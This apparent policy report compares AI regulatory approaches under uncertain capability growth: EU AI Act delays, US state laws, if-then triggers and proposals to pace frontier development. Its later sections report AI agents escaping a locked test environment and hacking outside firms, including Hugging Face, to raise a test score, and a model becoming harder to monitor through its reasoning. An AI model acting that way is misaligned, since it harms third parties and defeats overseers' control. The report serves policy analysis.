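The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, but the high-risk duties, central to the original proposal, do not yet apply.

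Legislators had planned to start those duties on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. These dates relied on a forecast of how quickly European standards bodies would work, as well as one about AI. The easiest way for a company to prove compliance is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that these bodies write at the Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the European Parliament's researchers report that the others are still in development.

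In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI to amend the Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. The Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and fixed the start at 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

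The official reasons for the delay are late standards, delays in setting up national authorities, and higher compliance costs than expected. None of these concerns the pace of AI. The original timetable wrongly assumed that the standards committees would finish on time, and the new dates rely on the same assumption. If the remaining standards are late, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties again.

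### What sixteen months are worth

The duties for listed uses moved by 16 months. How much AI changes in that time depends on how quickly the time horizon doubles.

| Pace | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0 | none |
| Doubling every 7 months | 2.3 | 4.9-fold |
| Doubling every 4.3 months | 3.7 | 13-fold |
| Doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure | 4.4 | 22-fold |

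These figures overstate how much most high-risk systems will change, since many still use old statistical methods. A bank's credit-scoring program may be the same in December 2027 as in August 2026. Recruitment tools built on language models could change a great deal, and the people writing standards for them have to describe tests for systems that don't exist yet.

The delay does some harm however fast AI advances. Until December 2027, people refused a job or a loan because of a faulty AI system will lack the protections that the Act was originally due to provide in 2026.

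The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older products. If a provider has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. If progress is fast, the exemption matters little, because most providers will soon redesign their products and lose it. On a plateau, a company could sell the same exempt system for ten years. The rule also gives providers a reason to rush products to market before the deadline and delay improving them afterwards.

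Critics disagree about what is wrong with the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Omnibus missed a chance to cut excessive demands on high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks Brussels has only gained time. If the requirements are too heavy, postponing them won't make them lighter. By contrast, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, see the Omnibus as deregulation in response to geopolitical competition, and as a sign that the EU's "future-proof" law was already wavering.

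In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues asked European experts what would keep AI rules relevant. They used a Policy Delphi, a series of questionnaires designed to bring out disagreements about policy rather than produce a single forecast. The experts largely agreed that future-proofing would depend more on implementing and enforcing the law than on its scope or technical details. Only 29 of the 203 people invited took part, and very few came from industry, so the study is weak evidence of what European experts in general believe. Later events have supported the panel's conclusion, however. The high-risk timetable failed because standards and authorities weren't ready, a problem that a better definition of high-risk AI would not have solved.

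EU lawmakers usually try to make rules last by keeping them technology-neutral, which means regulating what a technology does, whatever method it uses. Neutral wording keeps a rule from becoming outdated when new methods are invented, but somebody still has to write the standards and hire the inspectors.

### Three state laws and a voluntary accord

American states have mostly begun by requiring developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the aim as building the evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. A duty to publish stays relevant as models change because developers describe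 their newest models each time, but relying on it assumes that legislators will still have time to act on what they learn.

The Paypers reports that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, while New York will give them 72 hours from January 2027. This difference has little to do with progress in capability, since even a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by only about 10% in 15 days. The deadline reflects how fast drafters expect harm to spread. Fifteen days may be fine for a fault that a developer finds in its own tests, but it's a long time if an agent is breaking into other companies' computers.

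Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, at least 17 months after the governor signed the law. A year between audits is long compared with the few months between model releases. Findings about how a company tests its models and who can stop a release will outlast any one model, but an audit of a particular model may be out of date before the auditor finishes writing it up.

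The federal government has moved faster, but without a binding law. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, about three months after the signing. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check. The deadlines suit fast progress, but companies can miss them without breaking the law.

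The accord's name also suggests a faster pace than its scope does. The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that an executive order told federal agencies to use the term without changing the legal definition of AI. A rule's definitions and dates are therefore a better guide to the pace it assumes than its title.

### Questions to ask of any rule

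The following questions bring out the pace that drafters have assumed, even if they never discussed it.

- **What does the rule measure, and what does it aim to control?** If it measures compute to control capability, ask how fast methods are improving. If it measures revenue, ask whether a company could build a dangerous model before it has many customers.
- **How old will the evidence be when the first duty applies?** Add up the time for drafting, negotiation, standards and any transition period, then divide by the doubling time. Three years at 4.3 months per doubling means more than eight doublings, or about 330-fold growth.
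- **Would the rule still make sense if AI stopped improving today?** A requirement that depends on companies replacing their products, such as one that exempts existing designs, may never reach the systems that people actually use.
- **Who can change the details without a new law, and what makes them do it?** A power to update "when necessary" leaves an agency free to do nothing. A yearly duty to recommend changes still depends on someone accepting the recommendations.
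- **How many new models will appear between two reviews or audits?** If the answer is more than one or two, inspectors should spend most of their time on the company's procedures.
- **What happens if somebody is late?** The duties can start without the standards, or wait for them. Drafters who haven't chosen between these leave legislators to decide in a hurry, as the EU did in July 2026.

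## Acting early, waiting or setting triggers: choosing a rule when the pace is unknown

Legislators who don't know how fast AI will improve still have to decide when to act. They can impose strict rules now, wait for better evidence, or decide in advance what evidence will bring a rule into force.

### What waiting gains and what it can lose

Suppose a rule costs 3 units and would prevent a loss of 20 that has a 25% chance of happening. Never imposing the rule would cost 5 on average (25% × 20). If a year of research would reveal, before any loss occurs, whether the rule is needed, legislators could wait and impose it only if it is. That would cost 0.75 on average (25% × 3), or 2.25 less than imposing the rule now. This saving is the option value of waiting, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives.

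If half of the loss happened during that year and could not be undone, waiting would cost 3.25 on average (25% × (10 + 3)), slightly more than acting at once. In this example, waiting is better only if less than 45% of the loss happens during the year. Fast progress makes waiting riskier because harm may come sooner, while the research takes just as long.

### When faster progress calls for slower adoption

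Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to the adoption of AI. In their economic model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, and some industries that have adopted it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will come. An industry should switch when:

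αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

- Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the industry.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming.
- η is the chance that the industry can't switch back.
- δ sets the size of the damage, which grows with the quality of the new technology.
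- ρ is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future gains and losses, and g_O and g_N are the two technologies' growth rates.

The left-hand side is the extra output from switching now, and the right-hand side is the expected loss from being stuck with the new technology after a disaster.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the chance of disaster starts at 20% and falls to about 8% after 20 years without one. If one occurred, half of the industries using the new technology would be stuck with it. Adoption across all industries should take about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

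Faster growth delays adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage. Waiting also gives up relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result applies only to industries where the damage would exceed the benefits; in other industries, faster growth favours earlier adoption.

The result also depends on the discount rate. Acemoglu and Lensman use 4%, just above the faster growth rate, so losses in the distant future count heavily. Using 6% in the same formula reverses the order, with the faster technology fully adopted in about 24 years and the slower one in about 31. The model therefore supports caution in the most dangerous uses more strongly than it supports slower adoption whenever AI improves faster.

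It also assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more, which would favour trying it in a few industries first.

Private firms adopt AI too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down, but a single tax for all industries may not be enough. Social media companies, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great harm to everyone else. A regulatory sandbox deals with this by letting low-risk industries adopt freely and making high-risk ones wait until a set date.

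Irreversibility can also be a reason to delay rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments find it hard to change course once they have committed to a way of regulating. Legislators therefore have to judge whether acting too early or too late would be harder to correct. They can repeal a law, however slowly, but a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

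### Liability after harm or approval before release

Under liability law, a developer pays compensation after its product causes harm. This duty is the same whether AI progress plateaus or accelerates, so legislators don't need to forecast the pace. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why this incentive may be too weak. Customers can't easily judge how safe an AI system is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians. At the time, it was also unclear who would be liable for harm done by autonomous systems. Bankruptcy also limits liability, since a company worth $10 billion can't pay for $100 billion of damage.

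Approval before release can prevent harm that money can't repair, but its effectiveness depends much more on the pace of change. Suppose a review takes 12 months. If progress has plateaued, the model is still up to date when the regulator approves it. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the best systems can handle tasks about seven times as long by then. The developer may also be using newer models internally, which a rule about release doesn't cover.

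Winter and Bullock oppose requiring proof of safety before release, partly because too much regulation can also do harm. They argue that restrictions on nuclear power led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented. Yet they point out that hardly anyone wants a free market in nuclear weapons. The case for prior approval is strongest where a single release could do enormous, irreversible damage, while liability is probably enough for something like a faulty scheduling assistant.

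### Would strict rules lose a race?

Opponents of early regulation often argue that it would let a rival country take the lead. At a summit in Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off."

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) rejects three assumptions behind this argument: that deregulating gives a country a lasting lead, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that moving faster makes the country safer. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty. And if each country drops its safeguards to keep up with the others, all of them become more vulnerable.

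The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong, although test scores can also converge because both sides are close to the maximum score. The evidence that rules help innovation is weaker for AI, because much of it comes from environmental regulation, where companies had years to redesign their products.

A lead matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every seven months, a three-month lead makes a system about 1.35 times as capable as its rival. If AI research became self-sustaining and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would make the system eight times as capable, and the leader could use it to pull further ahead. The argument for racing is therefore strongest under acceleration, which is also when a mistake by the leader could do the most damage.

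The argument is also much stronger against some rules than others. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. That would hardly slow a country enough to lose its lead, but a year-long approval process might.

### Building capacity before choosing the rules

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality," in which governments would avoid heavy regulation for now while building their ability to regulate quickly and competently later. They would require companies to report on their most advanced models, protect whistleblowers, test models themselves and help developers guard against theft. They would also hire more technical experts than they currently need and could keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies.

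The proposal assumes that AI could within ten years transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, that nobody knows what risks and benefits it will bring, that some government oversight will be necessary, and that the institutions needed for this oversight take years to build. The last assumption matters most for timing, because a government that starts hiring only once the danger is obvious may have nobody qualified to respond.

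Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on this. They reason that, given the stakes, even a 5% chance of helping would justify it. This is a good argument for spending much more, but it gives little guidance on priorities. Qualified people are scarce, and an expert who spends a week testing frontier models can't spend that week helping a hospital fix its software.

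Stronger agencies might also regulate too eagerly or abuse their powers. Winter and Bullock would rely on elected bodies to supervise the agencies, and they leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal because those powers could be abused.

Winter and Bullock say most of these measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled and transformative systems were clearly not coming. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, gives a reason to keep them anyway. During a plateau, politicians may lose interest in safety and stop trusting the people who warned them, while chips get cheaper and more of society comes to depend on AI. When a new method arrives, developers can immediately use far more computing power, and the resulting systems can spread much faster than the first chatbots did.

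Leicht illustrates this by imagining that language models had been invented when computing was 100 times cheaper. At the recent rate of improvement, 1.49-fold a year, costs would take more than 11 years to fall that much. During a five-year plateau, they would fall about sevenfold. A plateau caused by a collapse in funding would also slow the building of AI data centres. The danger after a short plateau is therefore smaller than Leicht's example suggests, but a government that had just dismissed its AI testers would still be poorly prepared for progress to resume after a sevenfold fall in costs.

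### How an if-then commitment works

A government that can act must still decide when. An if-then commitment sets the timing in advance by requiring certain safeguards if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay the model.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the trigger is a model that could guide a malicious person with no relevant expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The threshold might be a success rate above 10% for people with a college education, $50,000 and six months. The developer would then have to ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such help and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model.

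People who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on such a commitment. Those who expect the capability next year expect the safeguards then too, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing.

The testing is difficult because nobody can ask volunteers to build a real weapon. Researchers can give them similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions that are much easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably not dangerous in this way, but a model that passes might not be either. Developers can leave a safety margin by adding safeguards when a model gets close to the trigger.

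If-then commitments work better against a few large disasters than against harm that builds up through many small incidents. Gradual damage to education or public debate, for example, may not begin with the arrival of any single capability.

### What happened when models reached the triggers

Anthropic introduced a policy of this kind in 2023 and in February 2026 reviewed how it had worked. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models by then passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

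Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, and in that respect the commitment worked. But it had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and the ambiguous results were weak evidence that they should.

In the same revision, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough. Its main reason was that less careful competitors would overtake it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another problem with the old policy. The company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it to add expensive safeguards or stop work. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep, but they think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks.

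Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had already warned in his Carnegie paper that voluntary commitments were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. By July, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4. Frequent revision helps a company keep up with its own models, but outsiders can't rely on a trigger that the company can rewrite by itself.

OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold had a clearer effect. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In expert-led tests, it found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and wrote working attacks. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused the model about a month before its September release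 because it triggered safety protocols. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開* (2026) adds that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and is opening its advanced functions in stages.

The trigger therefore led to a short delay and restricted access. The version of OpenAI's policy that Carnegie described would have required the company to stop developing any model that was still "critical" after safeguards. Whether a month was long enough depends on how well the safeguards work, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

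The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already met conditions, such as deceptive behavior, that would have led people in 2020 to call for a pause. It proposes that companies act as if they had committed to pausing under those conditions. This is a useful check against gradually getting used to danger. But people in 2020 knew much less about these systems, so some of their triggers would probably have been poor.

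### Comparing the choices by regret

The table below compares three policies using invented losses, where lower is better. Strict rules do poorly on a plateau because they delay useful products for little benefit. Waiting causes no loss on a plateau but is disastrous if progress accelerates.

| Policy | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
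| Waiting | 0 | 4 | 20 | 18 |
| Capacity plus triggers | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Regret is the extra loss from not having chosen the best policy for what happened. If AI accelerates, waiting leads to a loss of 20 and strict rules to a loss of 2, so the regret from waiting is 18. Capacity plus triggers has the smallest worst-case regret, which makes it attractive to legislators who can't agree on probabilities.

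Waiting can still be the better choice for someone who is confident that AI won't accelerate. Suppose steady progress is impossible and acceleration has probability p. Waiting costs 20p on average, while capacity plus triggers costs (1 − p) + 6p, or 1 + 5p. Waiting therefore costs less only if p is below 1/15, or about 7%. Any chance of steady progress lowers that limit, because waiting also costs more than capacity plus triggers when progress is steady.

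Probabilities can also favour strict rules. The appliedAI Institute put the chance of marginal improvement at 5%, continued progress at 50% and acceleration at 45%. With those odds, the average loss is 2.7 for strict rules, 3.75 for triggers and 11 for waiting. If the odds were 25%, 50% and 25%, triggers would have the lowest average loss at 2.75, compared with 3.5 for strict rules and 7 for waiting.

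Changing a single loss in the first table can also change which policy has the smallest worst-case regret.

| Change to the invented losses | Strict rules | Waiting | Triggers | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules cost 3 on a plateau, not 6 | 3 | 18 | 4 | Strict rules |
| Waiting costs 5 under acceleration, not 20 | 6 | 3 | 4 | Waiting |
| Triggers cost 10 under acceleration, not 6 | 6 | 18 | 8 | Strict rules |

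People may therefore agree about the pace of AI progress but disagree about policy because they differ on how burdensome the rules are or how much damage a late response would allow. The numbers also don't show who would be affected. Strict rules mostly burden companies and their customers, while a disaster may harm people who have never used AI.

### How much warning a trigger gives

Triggers would do more harm under acceleration if they left too little time to respond. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon and legislators set the trigger at an eighth of that level, three doublings earlier. They get 21 months' warning if the time horizon doubles every seven months, but only about 13 if it doubles every 4.3 months.

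That time has to cover detection, decision and enforcement. Detection might take three months, including repeat tests to confirm the result. The EU's Digital Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is quick for legislation. Another four months for companies to comply and inspectors to check them would bring the total to 15 months.

| Doubling time | Warning | With a 15-month response |
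|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 6 months to spare |
| 4.3 months | 13 months | 2 months late |
| 3.6 months | 11 months | 4 months late |

Legislators could set the trigger earlier. Setting it four doublings ahead would give 17 months' warning at the middle pace, but the trigger would apply to less capable systems and cause more false alarms. If progress plateaued, companies might have to follow rules against a danger that never came.

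The better solution is to pass the law in advance, so that officials only have to confirm that a model has met the condition. If that took one month instead of eight, the whole response would take eight months and fit within all three warning times. This approach would also require testers and inspectors already in their jobs, so triggers depend on the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build.

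Even then, the margin for error would be small, because METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. If the measured horizon were too low by that much, the trigger would come late and leave only 1.8 doublings, or just under eight months at the middle pace.

Detection may also get harder as models improve. In May, METR couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so a trigger set at 20 hours would have been difficult to apply. According to InfoQ, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor by reading its reasoning. Officials may therefore need several triggers, such as test results, serious incidents and whistleblower evidence, so that one failed test doesn't leave them without warning.

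### Testing a policy against scenarios

Governments can look for such weaknesses by stress-testing a policy. They assume a scenario has come true, work through how the policy would operate in it, and revise whatever fails. Then they repeat this with other scenarios and look for a version that works tolerably well in all of them.

A trigger based on the time horizon would have different problems in the different British scenarios. In Open Frontier, capability grows slowly, so the trigger might not apply until criminals already had cheap downloadable models. A second trigger, based on the number of attacks, would help. In Take-Off, so many models might reach the threshold at once that there wouldn't be enough inspectors. In Transformation Economy, the rule could control dangerous models and still do nothing for people who lose their jobs.

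Scenarios alone can't show whether a response would arrive on time. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends combining them with specific, quantified projections. A minister who learns that enforcement would begin two months late can change the timetable, whereas a warning that "regulators struggle to keep up" is too vague to act on.

A scenario may also assume that companies will simply obey. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that they adapt to rules, for example by splitting a system into parts that each fall outside a high-risk category. A developer facing a time-horizon trigger might sell several weaker agents that work well together. Paz suggests simulating such responses before a rule takes effect. This could reveal loopholes, but a simulation includes only the kinds of behaviour its designers allowed for. Officials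 could also pay experienced industry lawyers to look for ways around the draft rule.

The choice of scenarios also limits the test. None of the five British scenarios includes a true plateau or combines fast capability growth with slow diffusion. Testing each scenario separately can miss a change from one to another. Suppose AI progress stalls for three years and a government closes its testing team to save money. In the fourth year, a new method produces a dangerous model within months. The trigger is still law, but the government no longer has a team to run the tests.

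## Rules that set the pace of development

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast frontier AI is developed. A government can try to do this instead of preparing for whatever pace AI reaches. In 2026 the idea went from an open letter to a bill in the California Senate in just over four months.

### From a letter to a bill

AI companies that want to slow down face a prisoner's dilemma. If all the leading developers slowed down together, they would have more time for safety work and none would lose its place. But each does better by not slowing down, and one that slows down alone falls behind.

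Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used this comparison in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment. The agents had hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, responded that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

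A week after that disclosure, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It asked for "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) rather than a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), so people with very different forecasts could sign it.

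Amodei (2026) was more definite in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down now because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because of the Hugging Face attack. A more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about such dangers, but argued that with today's models, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

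In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators embedded in each company. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and let the government hold back dangerous models. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would voluntarily adopt a 14-day waiting period and delay its next training run.

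A week later, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California. Its sponsors include the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). The bill combines a waiting period with a cap on research compute, both starting on 1 April 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill doesn't yet specify the length of the wait or the level of the cap. They work mostly at the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's sponsors. On the day Becker introduced SB 27, California lawmakers also proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

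### A wait before a model helps build the next

A waiting period limits what a developer may do with its own newest model. Under SB 27 it would work like this:

1. The developer finishes training a frontier model. The wait runs from the last change to the model's parameters.
2. During the wait, the developer may test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work.
3. The developer's researchers may not use it to automate frontier AI research, so they go on using older models.
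4. When the wait ends, they can use the new model to help build its successor.

Anthropic's own wait is 14 days for each model that advances the frontier. Amodei suggests that a law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) had suggested about nine months.

The delay depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. Suppose a developer would need G days to build its next model with free use of the newest one, and the newest model makes research k times as fast as its predecessor did. During a wait of W days, the researchers get only W/k days' worth of work done. The next model therefore takes this long:

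G + W × (1 − 1/k)

For a wait of 60 days, the formula gives the following times between models.

| Research speed with the new model | Six-month generation | Two-month generation |
|---|---|---|
| Same as with the old one | 180 days | 60 days |
| 1.25 times as fast | 192 days | 72 days |
| Twice as fast | 210 days | 90 days |
| Old model useless, so research stops during the wait | 240 days | 120 days |

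With six-month generations and modest improvements, a 60-day wait slows development by about 7%. With two-month generations and a doubling of research speed each time, the same wait makes each generation 50% longer. The rule slows development more as AI progress speeds up, so legislators don't have to forecast the pace correctly when they write it. A 60-day wait also allows at most six rounds a year of new models helping to build their successors, however fast the models work, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

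The AI Futures Project has modelled the same proposals in more detail. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In the same model, a 14-day wait delays the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout.

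In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that an AI nobody can stop is six generations of Claude away, in which case six waits would delay it by 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because some progress would continue during each wait. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and a small first step. That description is fair, since the wait may show whether a company can keep a new model away from its own researchers at all.

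### A cap on research compute

SB 27 would also limit the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The cap and the wait would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker expects five companies to meet those criteria, according to Focal News. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

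A cap on the share of compute used for research could slow development at once, because it would limit how many experiments and AI researchers a company could run. But a fixed percentage causes only a one-off delay if total compute keeps growing. Suppose a developer uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research, and a new cap of 30% forces it to cut that to 30 units. If its total compute triples every year, its research compute will be back at 60 units in less than eight months and will keep growing as fast as it did before the cap. To keep growth slower, the state would have to keep lowering the percentage.

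The developer could also avoid the cut by doubling its total compute to 200 units and using all the new chips to serve customers. Its 60 units of research would then be 30% of the total. This is realistic only while customers want that much more AI, as they did in 2026.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland and colleagues propose much stricter limits as an example. Developers would use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25%, to discourage them from passing off capability research as safety work. A company would gain little from improving its models this way if its competitors could read how it was done.

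### Delaying a training run

Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developer intends. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

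Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which is probably slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. Releasing a model six weeks late can still lose customers to a competitor, even if it doesn't slow the underlying research much. The delay may be worthwhile for its security benefits alone, since a thief who copied the model could ignore every other safeguard.

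### The three rules at different speeds

The table applies each rule to the three paces of progress. The figures for the waiting period assume that each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast under steady progress and twice as fast under acceleration.

| Rule | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day wait | Rarely matters, because new models are hardly better than old ones | Adds 12 days to a six-month generation | Adds 30 days to a two-month generation |
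| Fixed cap on research compute | Slows the search for a new method | Delays progress once, then compute growth makes up the cut | Limits the number of AI researchers, but only until the company buys more chips |
| Six-week training delay | Costs little | Postpones one model by up to six weeks | Hardly slows research, which continues meanwhile |

Of these rules, only the cap could do real harm during a plateau, because progress would then depend on finding a new method and the cap would limit the experiments that might lead to one. Officials could lift the cap at a quarterly review if they recognised the plateau. The waiting period needs no such decision, so it is the better choice for legislators who have no idea what pace to expect.

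### Complying without slowing down

Enforcing a waiting period requires knowing when training ended and what the developer's staff and agents have used the model for since. Enforcing a cap requires adding up the work of hundreds of thousands of chips and sorting it by purpose. Amodei would rely on embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, an arrangement that already exists in banking. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

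SB 27's checks would start late. White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, reports that developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and their use of compute, and that independent evaluators would verify them. But Lifland and colleagues note that the verification begins only in October 2028, 18 months after the limits, and that the regulator can't audit companies in the meantime. They also identify several ways around the bill:

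- **Using smaller models.** The wait and the cap cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer could do its research with a new model just below that line.
- **Choosing how to count.** The bill measures compute in operations and lets each developer choose the method. A company could pick the method and the assignment of chips that make its research share look smallest.
- **Using other companies.** A start-up could buy access to the new model on its first day, use it for AI research and pass the results back to the developer.

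The first loophole is less serious if the wait is short. The largest known training run used about 50 times as much compute as the threshold. If methods improve tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess, it would take about 20 months before a model just below the threshold could match one that size. Even at MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year, it would take nearly a year. A developer would therefore probably do better to wait 60 days than to switch to a small model. A nine-month wait would make small models much more tempting, particularly if methods are now improving faster than these estimates.

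The penalties could also be too weak. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of global revenue that the bill leaves blank, whichever is greater. Anthropic's revenue was about $82 million a day by the spring of 2026, so $1 million would be little more than 1% of that. Whether the fines deter anyone will depend largely on the missing percentage.

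### China and open models

The most common objection to pacing is that it would let China catch up. Amodei shares this concern and gives it as a reason not to pause altogether. He proposes a limited slowdown combined with export controls and talks with China. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

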